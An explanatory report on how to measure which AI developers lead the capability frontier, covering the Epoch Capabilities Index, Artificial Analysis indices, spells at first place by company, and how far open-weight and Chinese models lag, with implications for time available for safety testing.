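# How long AI developers stay ahead, and what that means for safety governance

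## What does it mean to lead in AI, and how is a lead measured?

The AI frontier is the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. These models are large neural networks that write text and code and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies that train them are called developers. The main US developers are OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta (Muse Spark). Their closest Chinese rivals are Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Z.ai (GLM). According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the typical leading model since early 2024 has held first place for about seven weeks.

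Developers train a model in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Later stages teach it to follow instructions, to work through a problem before answering, and to use tools. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. Many developers keep the trained parameters (the "weights") to themselves and sell access to the model. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Open-weight models can also take relatively little compute to train. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored almost the same on Epoch's index as OpenAI's GPT-5 had eight months earlier. By Epoch AI's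 rough estimates, it used about a seventh of the training compute.

The length of a lead matters for safety because a developer that is ahead can use the extra time to be careful. Suppose a company has finished a model and its safety staff want eight more weeks to look for dangerous abilities. If the nearest rival is seven months behind, the company can grant the eight weeks and still release first. If the rival is five weeks behind, the same delay gives up first place, perhaps to a company that tests less, and a model of that strength comes out at nearly the same time anyway. Such delays already happen. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) guesses that American companies' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to their lead over Chinese rivals, beyond what public scores show. A month is a small part of a seven-month lead but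 more than half of a seven-week one. Planners therefore need to know how long a developer's lead is, which depends a good deal on how they measure it.

### From benchmarks to a capability index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For example, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair faults in real software. A single benchmark is a poor guide to who leads, because each one separates models only within a certain range of ability. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found that the five best coding models scored within 1.3 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench, while their scores on GPQA Diamond differed by up to 9.1 points. A benchmark can also be too hard to separate weaker models. GPT-2 was much better than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a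 set of very difficult mathematics problems.

A capability index gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one number per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rests on a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out. They borrowed the idea from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has one unknown quantity, its ability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula that connects them is

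expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. A more able model should score higher and a less able one lower, and the slope determines how fast the score changes with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4), WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. Moving from 140 to 150 on the index should raise a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is more sensitive to differences in ability, but its useful life is short because a model passes from 20% to 80% on it within about 13 index points, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

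Epoch estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes by collecting every score it can find or produce and having a computer search for the values that best reproduce all the scores together. In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four in five of the possible scores were missing. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on one scale if both share benchmarks with other models. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any steady rise over time comes from the scores and not from an assumption in the method.

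The fit does not determine the scale. Adding ten to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. Epoch therefore had to fix two points by hand, and it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 152 is meaningful only relative to those points, as a score above GPT-5's by a tenth of the distance between the two models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a rule of thumb from when the index launched, that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete about half the time.

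The current version draws on more than 50 benchmarks. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end carry little information. It publishes a 90% interval around each estimate.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that ability is not one thing, but defend using a single number because it works tolerably well. Their fitted values accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in actual results on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The errors follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images, and Gemini models tending to do the reverse. Two developers with equal ECI scores can thus differ widely in the specific skill that matters to a particular safety question.

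### Votes and averages

Arena, the website that began as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by human preference. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. From many such votes Arena computes ratings on the Elo scale familiar from chess, in which the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating)/400))

A 100-point advantage corresponds to winning about 64% of votes. The curve has the same shape as the ECI's, with an opponent in place of a benchmark, but an Arena rating reflects what voters happen to ask and what they like in an answer. A voter who cannot check a proof may well choose a wrong one because it is more persuasive. Arena ratings also need a constant supply of voters, which is one of the reasons Ho and colleagues give for their own approach. The two kinds of ranking can disagree about which model leads.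 In July 2026, scaling01 reports, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked first, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on an arena where people judge web pages built by models. On the ECI, it was five points below Claude Fable 5.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index more simply, as a weighted average of test scores. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version covers nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Version 4.1, from June 2026, gave 20% of the weight to professional office tasks, 16% to work at a computer's command line and 14% to a simulated banking service, but only 6% to GPQA (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A ten-point gain on the office tasks therefore raised a model's index by two points, while the same gain on GPQA raised it by 0.6. In the ECI, how much a test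 counts depends on its estimated difficulty and slope rather than on weights that someone chooses.

Scores on an averaged index also stop being comparable when its makers change the tests, which they must do as models master them. VentureBeat reported that the top scores dropped from 73 to 50 or below when version 4.0 arrived. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 and 50 on version 4.3, according to a company post reproduced in the newsletter The Code, even though the model had not become worse. Measuring a lead this way therefore requires scoring both models on the same version. Artificial Analysis has since added a second index, the Progress Index, for comparisons over time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an item response estimate, which puts it in the same family as the ECI.

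### Four measures of a lead

Even with the index settled, people mean several different things by the size of a lead.

Time at the top is the number of days a model or developer holds first place before losing it. A developer can hold first place longer than any one of its models. GPT-5.4 Pro lost first place to GPT-5.5 Pro after 49 days, but both are OpenAI models, so the company's time at the top continued.

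The score gap is the difference in index points between leader and follower on one date. It is the easiest measure to compute and needs no historical data. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used it to check how up to date academic research on AI is. The paper defined the frontier as the publicly available model with the highest ECI at the time, and found that the median study had tested models 10.45 points below it.

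Backward lag measures the gap as the time since the leader first reached the follower's current score. Catch-up time is how long the follower will take, from now, to reach the leader's current score. People usually quote backward lag, as scaling01 points out, because catch-up time is a forecast until the follower reaches that score.

The last three measures agree when leader and follower improve at the same steady rate. Backward lag and catch-up time are then equal, and both are the score gap divided by that rate. Ho and colleagues used this reasoning in 2025 to conclude that the leading companies were probably a few months apart, because the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the study's original scale and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year.

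Real progress is less even. Models are released at intervals, so a lag can jump by weeks depending on which release is used for comparison. Followers may also improve faster or more slowly than the leader did. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models in July 2026 had a backward lag of about 6 months. The same lines project that Chinese models will reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model announced in April 2026, only in March 2027. That is a lag of 11 months when counted from the leader's release, a common variant of the measure. A planner who used the backward lag to estimate the time available would have underestimated it by nearly half.

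How long a developer stays in first place can differ even more from the other measures of a lead, because it depends only on the nearest rival. Two companies that trade first place every few weeks may both be far ahead of everyone else. The gap to the nearest rival matters to a company deciding whether it has time to wait, but a government trying to predict when a capability will be free to download needs to know how far behind the open-weight models are. It can learn almost nothing about that from a change in first place.

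### GLM-5.2 in June 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026. The table shows ECI scores for GLM-5.2 and five other models, first from Epoch AI's June data and then from the data Epoch used on 1 September, after refitting the index. Epoch's intervals are in brackets.

| Model | Released | ECI, June data | ECI, September data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | 150.48 (147.41–157.34) | 150.29 (148.88–152.47) |
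| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 November 2025 | 153.43 (150.88–160.43) | 153.06 (151.28–155.05) |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 156.22 (153.71–163.79) | 156.49 (154.63–158.35) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | 161.29 (158.43–170.30) | 161.71 (158.95–164.88) |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | 161.00 (158.16–169.22) | 162.48 (159.33–165.76) |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June 2026 | 152.72 (149.02–159.70) | 152.02 (150.20–154.01) |

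GLM-5.2 scored 152.72 in the June figures. Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to pass that level, 210 days earlier, so the backward lag was 6.9 months. Because Gemini 3 Pro was slightly better than GLM-5.2, the frontier may have crossed 152.72 somewhat before Gemini 3 Pro. The lag is 8.3 months if counted from the previous leader, GPT-5 Pro, and 7.2 months if the frontier is assumed to have risen in a straight line between those two models. About seven months is a fair summary.

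The score gap to GPT-5.5 Pro was 161.29 − 152.72 = 8.57 points. By the rule of thumb above, that is between one and two doublings of the time horizon, or tasks roughly three times as long. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, a gain of 8.57 points takes a little over seven months. The two measures agree, as expected when progress is steady.

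Yet *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a public tracker of open-weight models, puts the same model, GLM-5.2, only 3.4 months behind. It uses the same release date and the same procedure, which is to find the earliest closed model that reached the open model's score. The only difference is the scale, which is version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, level with GPT-5.4, released on 5 March. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 was 3.5 points short of GPT-5.4.

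Noise could explain the difference between the two indices in the June data, where GLM-5.2's interval reaches well past GPT-5.4's score. It is a less likely explanation in the September data, where GLM-5.2's interval ends at 154.01 and GPT-5.4's begins at 154.63. Moving GLM-5.2 from one end of its interval to the other, with every other model's score fixed, changes the lag only from 8.3 to 6.1 months. So the indices do give different results, most likely because they contain different tests. scaling01 estimates that 58% of the weight in version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's index fell on tasks in which a model acts as an agent and on fairly short coding problems. A developer that concentrates on those skills will look closer to the frontier on that index than on a broad mix of tests. Kimi K3's results differed in the same way a month later, with a backward lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial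 Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI.

Seven months is the better estimate of the lag in general capability. The 3.4-month figure is a reasonable estimate of the lag in everyday office and coding work done by agents, and that narrower measure may be more relevant for some risks. Both figures could be too short. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily for benchmarks, which would make the models look closer to the frontier than they are in use.

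By contrast, nobody could have known the catch-up time in June, because it ends on the day a follower reaches 161.29 and none had yet done so. Until then, one could only record a minimum. By 1 September, 77 days later, the best Chinese model was Kimi K3 at 157.33, still more than four points below GPT-5.5 Pro, whose score was 161.71 after the refit. The catch-up time was therefore longer than eleven weeks. Forecasts of when a follower would reach that level had wide ranges. For example, scaling01's trend for Z.ai alone reached 161 at the end of December 2026, with an interval from late October to the following April.

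### Statistical error in the indices

The September data put Claude Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.77 points, and the June data put it behind by 0.29. Each model's interval is more than five points wide, so neither dataset is precise enough to show which was better. Published rankings also disagreed. In June, ProPakistani (2026) reported that Epoch listed Claude Fable 5 first with 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro second with 160, while Epoch's own table of leads still had GPT-5.5 Pro first.

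However, overlapping intervals are weaker evidence of a tie than they seem. In the June data, even GPT-5, which defines the 150 mark, has an interval from 147.33 to 156.34. Some of that width must come from the whole scale stretching or shifting, which largely cancels out when you compare two models. GPT-5 is fixed exactly in the September data, so those intervals are the better guide to differences between models.

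Epoch AI counts any rise in the central estimate, however small, as a change of leader. It says several leads would last moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. For example, GPT-5's 61-day lead ended when GPT-5 Pro beat it by half a point or less. The September interval for GPT-5 Pro includes 150, so the two models are hard to tell apart. Gemini 3 Pro's interval lies wholly above 150, so if Epoch had required a clear difference, GPT-5's lead would have lasted 103 days, until Gemini 3 Pro appeared.

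Refitting also changes old scores, because all the scores are estimated together and each new result can affect them. Most changes are a fraction of a point. They don't change GLM-5.2's seven-month gap, because Gemini 3 Pro is still the first model to score above it. They matter when two models have nearly equal scores, which is common near the top.

The last spell in any such record is unfinished, so its length is only a minimum, and averaging it in as if it were complete makes leads look shorter than they are. Refitting the scores can also change which model holds the unfinished spell. In Epoch's June record, GPT-5.5 Pro was the current leader. On the September scores, its spell had ended on 9 June after 47 days, and Claude Fable 5 was the current leader, with 84 days at the top so far.

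## How long has any company stayed on top?

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Every later model that has lost first place held it for less than 100 days. Companies have stayed in first place longer than individual models since GPT-4's lead ended. OpenAI was first about 80% of the time between then and June 2026, and its longest unbroken lead in that period was 216 days.

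### Epoch AI's count of leading models

The 352 days come from a study announced in July in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI took the scores of 168 models released since January 2023, identified each one that outscored every earlier model, and counted the days until the next such release. The count starts with GPT-4 because older models have few benchmark results and noisy scores. After GPT-4, the models that led longest were OpenAI's o1 (98 days) and o1-mini (96), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84), and OpenAI's GPT-5 (61) and o3-pro (58).

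Epoch counts 17 models that took the lead after GPT-4, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. Its published scores show only 16, up to and including GPT-5.5 Pro, so the 17 may include GPT-4 itself. The median is about seven weeks either way. Fifteen of those 16 models had lost the lead, after a median of 49 days.

GPT-4 stayed on top so long because it started far ahead and progress was slow. The best rival model of 2023, Anthropic's Claude Instant, scored about five points lower. According to Epoch AI, the best models without step-by-step reasoning have improved by only six points a year, so five points is about ten months of progress.

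The date GPT-4's lead ended is very uncertain, so the figure of 352 days is too precise. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 1.0 points in Epoch's June data but by only 0.3 in the September data, where the interval for GPT-4's score is more than nine points wide. The index did not exist in 2023 or 2024, so the lead was reconstructed later and nobody could have looked it up at the time. GPT-4's lead is a record only among models released since 2023, because the index has no public scores for earlier ones. Based on provisional scores, Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that earlier models also led for long periods.

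### Spells by company

Of the 15 finished spells after GPT-4's, eight ended because OpenAI released a model better than its own leading one. A rival can't judge its chances of catching up from those changes, so the table counts consecutive leaders from the same company as one spell. The dates and scores come from Epoch. OpenAI's last spell ends only in the September data, because GPT-5.5 Pro was still narrowly ahead in the June data.

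| Company | In first place | Leading models (days each) | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 – 29 Feb 2024 | GPT-4 (352) | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 Feb – 9 Apr 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (40) | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 Apr – 20 Jun 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (34), GPT-4o (38) | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 Jun – 12 Sep 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84) | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 – 25 Mar 2025 | o1-mini (96), o1 (98) | 194 |
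| Google DeepMind | 25 Mar – 16 Apr 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (22) | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 Apr – 18 Nov 2025 | o3 (55), o3-pro (58), GPT-5 (61), GPT-5 Pro (42) | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | 18 Nov – 11 Dec 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (23) | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 – 9 Jun 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (56), GPT-5.3 Codex (28), GPT-5.4 Pro (49), GPT-5.5 Pro (47) | 180 |
| Anthropic | from 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | at least 84, by 1 September |

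After GPT-4, the median finished spell on top is 78 days, but spells differ greatly in length between companies. OpenAI's median is 187 days over four spells, Anthropic's is 62 days over two, and Google's is 22.5 days over two. The medians for Anthropic and Google are only the midpoints of two numbers. Still, all four of their spells were shorter than three months, while three of OpenAI's four lasted about six months or more.

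Some of the dates depend on what counts as a release. Google put out an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and a preview on 31 March. Using the later date would lengthen OpenAI's spell to 200 days and shorten Google's to 16. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it, so Google led that spring only among models the public could use.

Anthropic nearly took the lead on 5 February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. In the June data, both models scored higher than the previous leader, GPT-5.2 Pro, and OpenAI's new model scored 0.3 points higher than Anthropic's. If OpenAI had released its model a week later, Anthropic would have led for that week, and OpenAI's long spell in first place would appear in the table as two shorter ones.

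The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reads Epoch's chart as showing that GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals needed a long time to match, and that competition has become much fiercer since. The first claim is right, but the seven-week median is not enough to support the second, because more than half of those short spells ended when OpenAI replaced its own model. OpenAI's spells on top as a company lasted 72, 194, 216 and 180 days, so they have not become steadily shorter either.

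### Margins and release dates

The record gives only weak support for the idea that a leader with a bigger margin stays ahead longer. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, it led the best rival, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, by 5.8 points. That is about five months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, but Anthropic closed the gap in 47 days. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 began 7.5 points ahead of Google's best model, more than six months of progress at that pace, and Google passed it after 98 days.

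In August 2025, GPT-5 was only 3.1 points ahead of xAI's Grok 4, or less than three months of progress, but OpenAI kept first place for another 103 days.

A likely explanation is that score gaps cover only released models. A rival that looks five months behind may have a much better model nearly finished, and its release could close several months of the gap in one day. The leading company therefore can't tell from scores alone how long its lead will last. It also needs to know when its rivals will release their next models, which they have good reason to keep secret.

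Releases have also become frequent, and each one could change the order. Anthropic released six large models in the eight months from Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 to Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. OpenAI set four records on the index in the 133 days from 11 December to 23 April.

Models that don't lead fall in the rankings just as fast. Epoch AI's profile *Claude Opus 4.5* ranks that model second of 148 at release. By the time the best score on the index had reached 173, it was 61st of 240. GPT-5.2 was second of 151 when it came out in December 2025 and later 44th of 242, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. In each case, about 90 newly released models had joined the ranking in between. Most never came near first place, but dozens ranked above the model that had recently been second.

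### Counting only clear differences

Many of the changes of leader in the table involve differences smaller than the error in the scores. The next table applies two stricter rules to Epoch's September data. Under the moderate rule, a new model takes first place only if its whole 90% interval lies above the old leader's central estimate. Under the strict rule, the two models' intervals must not overlap.

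| Rule | Changes of company | Finished spells, in days |
|---|---|---|
| Any rise counts | 9 | OpenAI 352, Anthropic 40, OpenAI 72, Anthropic 84, OpenAI 194, Google 22, OpenAI 216, Google 23, OpenAI 180 |
| Moderate | 4 | OpenAI 464, Anthropic 84, OpenAI 432, Google 79 |
| Strict | 2 | OpenAI 980, Google 107 |

Under the strict rule, OpenAI held first place from March 2023 until Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, because no rival model in those 32 months was clearly better than OpenAI's best released model at the time. OpenAI regained first place with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. No model in the data through 2 August clearly beat it, not even GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Fable 5, because GPT-5.4 Pro's interval extends to 161.24.

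Some of these results are close. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fails the strict test against GPT-4 by 0.06 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the moderate test against o1 by 0.05. The strict test is also too harsh, because overlapping intervals are weak evidence of a tie. The moderate test is better, and by that test OpenAI stayed on top twice, for more than fourteen months each time.

These long spells overstate how much time a leading company has for safety work, because they measure how long it took a rival to become clearly better. A rival that has only drawn level can offer customers the same abilities long before the statistics show a change of leader. In spring 2024, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were within 1.5 points of one another. By the moderate rule, OpenAI was still in the middle of a 464-day lead, but if it had delayed a release by two months, customers would have had an equally good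 alternative.

### Other rankings, other leaders

The choice of index matters most when the top models are close together, as they were in summer 2026. Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July and immediately led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with 61 points, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported. Claude Fable 5 had scored 60 on version 4.1 of that index. On the ECI, Opus 5 was third with 161.59, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic was still the leading company on both indexes.

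At the next big release, in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score as Claude Fable 5.1. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra wrote about 27,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, while Claude Fable 5.1 wrote about 78,000. Customers who care about length or speed would not consider the two models tied, even though their average scores were the same.

Rankings based on human votes can differ by much more. Kimi K3 won July's vote on web pages but ranked eighth on the ECI at its release. That vote put a Chinese company in first place, which has never happened in Epoch's record.

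### Can a company that falls behind return?

Anthropic lost first place to o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and regained it 21 months later, with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In between, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about five and a half months behind the frontier when it was released in September 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 cut the gap to three and a half months in November, and the next three Opus models were each two to three months behind.

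Google started further behind. In December 2023, its Gemini 1.0 Pro scored nine points lower than GPT-4, which had been out for nine months. Fifteen months later, Google had the leading model.

Meta fell furthest. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1 405B was one point below the leader. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. The better of its two models on the index, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133.03, compared with 144.63 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI had passed Maverick's score almost seven months earlier.

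Most of the shortfall came from a single missing technique. Unlike o1 and its successors, Llama 4 did not work through a problem at length before answering. The best model without that step was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 137.63. About 7 of the 11.6 missing points were the gap between the best models with and without the technique, and fewer than 5 were the gap between GPT-4.5 and Meta's model.

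Meta then went a year without a new model on the index, and by the spring of 2026 its best score was nearly 19 months behind the frontier. Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, raised that score by 19.5 points and brought Meta to within 4.6 months of the frontier (3.9 months in the June data). This put Meta back among the other large companies, though not close to first place. Unlike Llama 4, whose weights anyone could download, Muse Spark was available only through Meta's own service. Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July and scored slightly higher, but the frontier had moved faster, and Meta was again almost seven months behind.

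The next table uses Epoch's September data to compare five American companies on three dates. It lists how many months earlier the frontier had passed each company's best released model, and how many points that model was below the leader.

| Company | 31 Dec 2024 | 31 Dec 2025 | 31 Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | leader | leader | 1.7 months, 0.8 points |
| Anthropic | 3.6 months, 8.4 points | 4.8 months, 5.1 points | leader |
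| Google DeepMind | 3.6 months, 7.5 points | 0.7 months, 2.0 points | 7.6 months, 7.9 points |
| xAI | 3.6 months, 11.9 points | 8.5 months, 8.2 points | 7.6 months, 8.6 points |
| Meta | 6.4 months, 13.7 points | 15.6 months, 22.0 points | 7.6 months, 8.2 points |

Several companies have the same number of months because one release passed all of them on the same day. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than the previous leader and outscored every model that Google, Anthropic and xAI released that year. In such cases, points distinguish the companies better than months do.

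Google had the best model in the world in early December 2025, but by the end of July 2026 it was level with Meta and xAI. This was partly because it released no large model after Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. The three models it added between May and July came from its smaller and cheaper Flash range, and none of them beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on the index. It is hard for outsiders to tell a long gap between large releases from a loss of ability until the next large model appears.

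So a company can recover from falling half a year behind, at least if it has Meta's or Google's resources. This is encouraging for a leader considering a delay, because it might regain first place after losing it for some months. But it is also a mistake to count only the current runner-up as a rival, since the company that ends a lead may have looked well out of the race a few months before.

### From September to December 2026

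Both leading companies kept replacing their models through the autumn. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the older model as deprecated only a few months after its September release. Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 by September and to 5.2 by November.

Claude Fable 5.2 raised the ECI record to 174, according to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data. That is about 11.5 points above Claude Fable 5's September score. At 14 points a year, that rise would have taken ten months, but it took about five. A small part of it may come from refitting the index, which also raised the scores of some older models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, which went from 150 to 152. Even subtracting two points, the frontier rose much faster than before.

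Globaia counts 12 changes of company at the top since GPT-4, three more than the nine in the table of spells. If the refit left those nine unchanged, the other three took place in the roughly five months between June and November. Anthropic was first at both the start and the end of that period, so it would then have lost first place to one rival, which lost it to another, before Anthropic took it back.

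## How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

No open-weight model or Chinese company has ever led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but neither group is far behind. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that a closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. Most other estimates from 2026 fall between three and seven months, but the lag is about eight to ten months on tests whose questions developers cannot see. The estimates differ partly because the lag varies by skill and partly because researchers measure it differently.

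### How the main estimates work

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months (its headline figure was three months). For each ECI score, its researchers measured the time between the first model of any kind reaching that score and the first open-weight model doing so. These times varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a month after that model came out.

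This kind of average includes only the scores that open-weight models have already reached, so it understates the lag if they take a long time to reach the rest. Epoch suspected that the average instead overstated the lag, because it had not yet scored several of the newest open-weight models.

In May 2026, Epoch AI switched to backward lag. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked back to the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months. To test significance, Epoch refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. It counted the older leader as not significantly better if the open-weight model beat it in at least 5% of the refits. That test is generous to open-weight models. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate,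 the average rose to six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows why the rule matters. It was the best open-weight model in Epoch's data at the end of May, with a score of 151.60. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.45 on 18 November 2025, so a plain comparison of scores puts Kimi K2.6 6.3 months behind on 28 May. But the gap of less than two points is well within the error, so Kimi K2.6 may count as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro under the generous rule, which would shorten its lag by at least three weeks.

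Six months is a better summary of the gap in early 2026 than four. Open-weight models scored an average of eight points below the frontier, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, eight points take almost seven months. The change from 3.5 to 4 months between Epoch's two studies is not evidence that the gap grew, because one study averaged catch-up times and the other averaged backward lags.

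Raschka measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time. He counted the days between the release of the first closed model to reach a given open-weight model's score and the day that model's weights became public. By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November.

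An open-weight model's lag is shortest on the day it is released and grows until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days at release to 93 days by 3 December because no better open-weight model came out in those 29 days. Epoch's daily average includes this growth and Raschka's release-day figures do not, so the two would differ even if both used the same scores.

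Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a fourth estimate, based on time horizons measured by the research group METR, that puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figure is close to the others. The report also says closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models can.

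### Public and private tests

Many of the benchmarks behind these indices are public, so developers can read the questions. A comparison from the spring of 2026 looked at nine public benchmarks and eight private ones separately. It divided each benchmark into thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long it took an open-weight model to cross each one after the first closed model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. Across about 110 crossings, the lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. These are backward lags, meaning that each gap is dated to when an open-weight model closed it. The comparison set aside thresholds that no open-weight model had crossed yet.

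Training towards known benchmarks is the most likely reason for the difference. Benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. A developer can also write thousands of practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark. The model learns from these, but the skill may be narrow, and it helps less on a private test. Closed developers do the same, but they probably depend on it less because they have more paying customers and learn from how those customers use their models.

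Other features of the comparison could also inflate the lag measured on private benchmarks. All three benchmarks in the reasoning category were private, so open-weight models may be weak at those puzzles whether or not the questions are secret. Testers who want to protect their questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation there lowers the score. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised closed models' results. The estimate of eight to ten months is therefore probably somewhat too long.

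Even so, the public figure probably understates the lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in September 2026 that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about seven months on a new test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. Developers had probably put little effort into this task. A claim that an open-weight model has caught up with the frontier therefore needs support from tests that its developer did not choose and could not practise for.

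### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The oldest of the three had been out for only seven weeks, so on Moonshot's own list Kimi K3 was no longer behind OpenAI. But 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested long documents, advanced mathematics, or knowledge relevant to cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

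Kimi K3 did better in outside rankings than on FrontierMath. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that it scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, against 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* describes it as the closest an open model had come to the frontier since DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the range of estimates for how far it lags.

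| Measure | Kind of lag | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Backward | 1.2–1.6 months (2.9 on trend lines) | scaling01 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Backward | 95 days, about 3 months | Raschka |
| Preliminary ECI | Backward | 4.4–5.3 months (6.1 on trend lines) | scaling01 |
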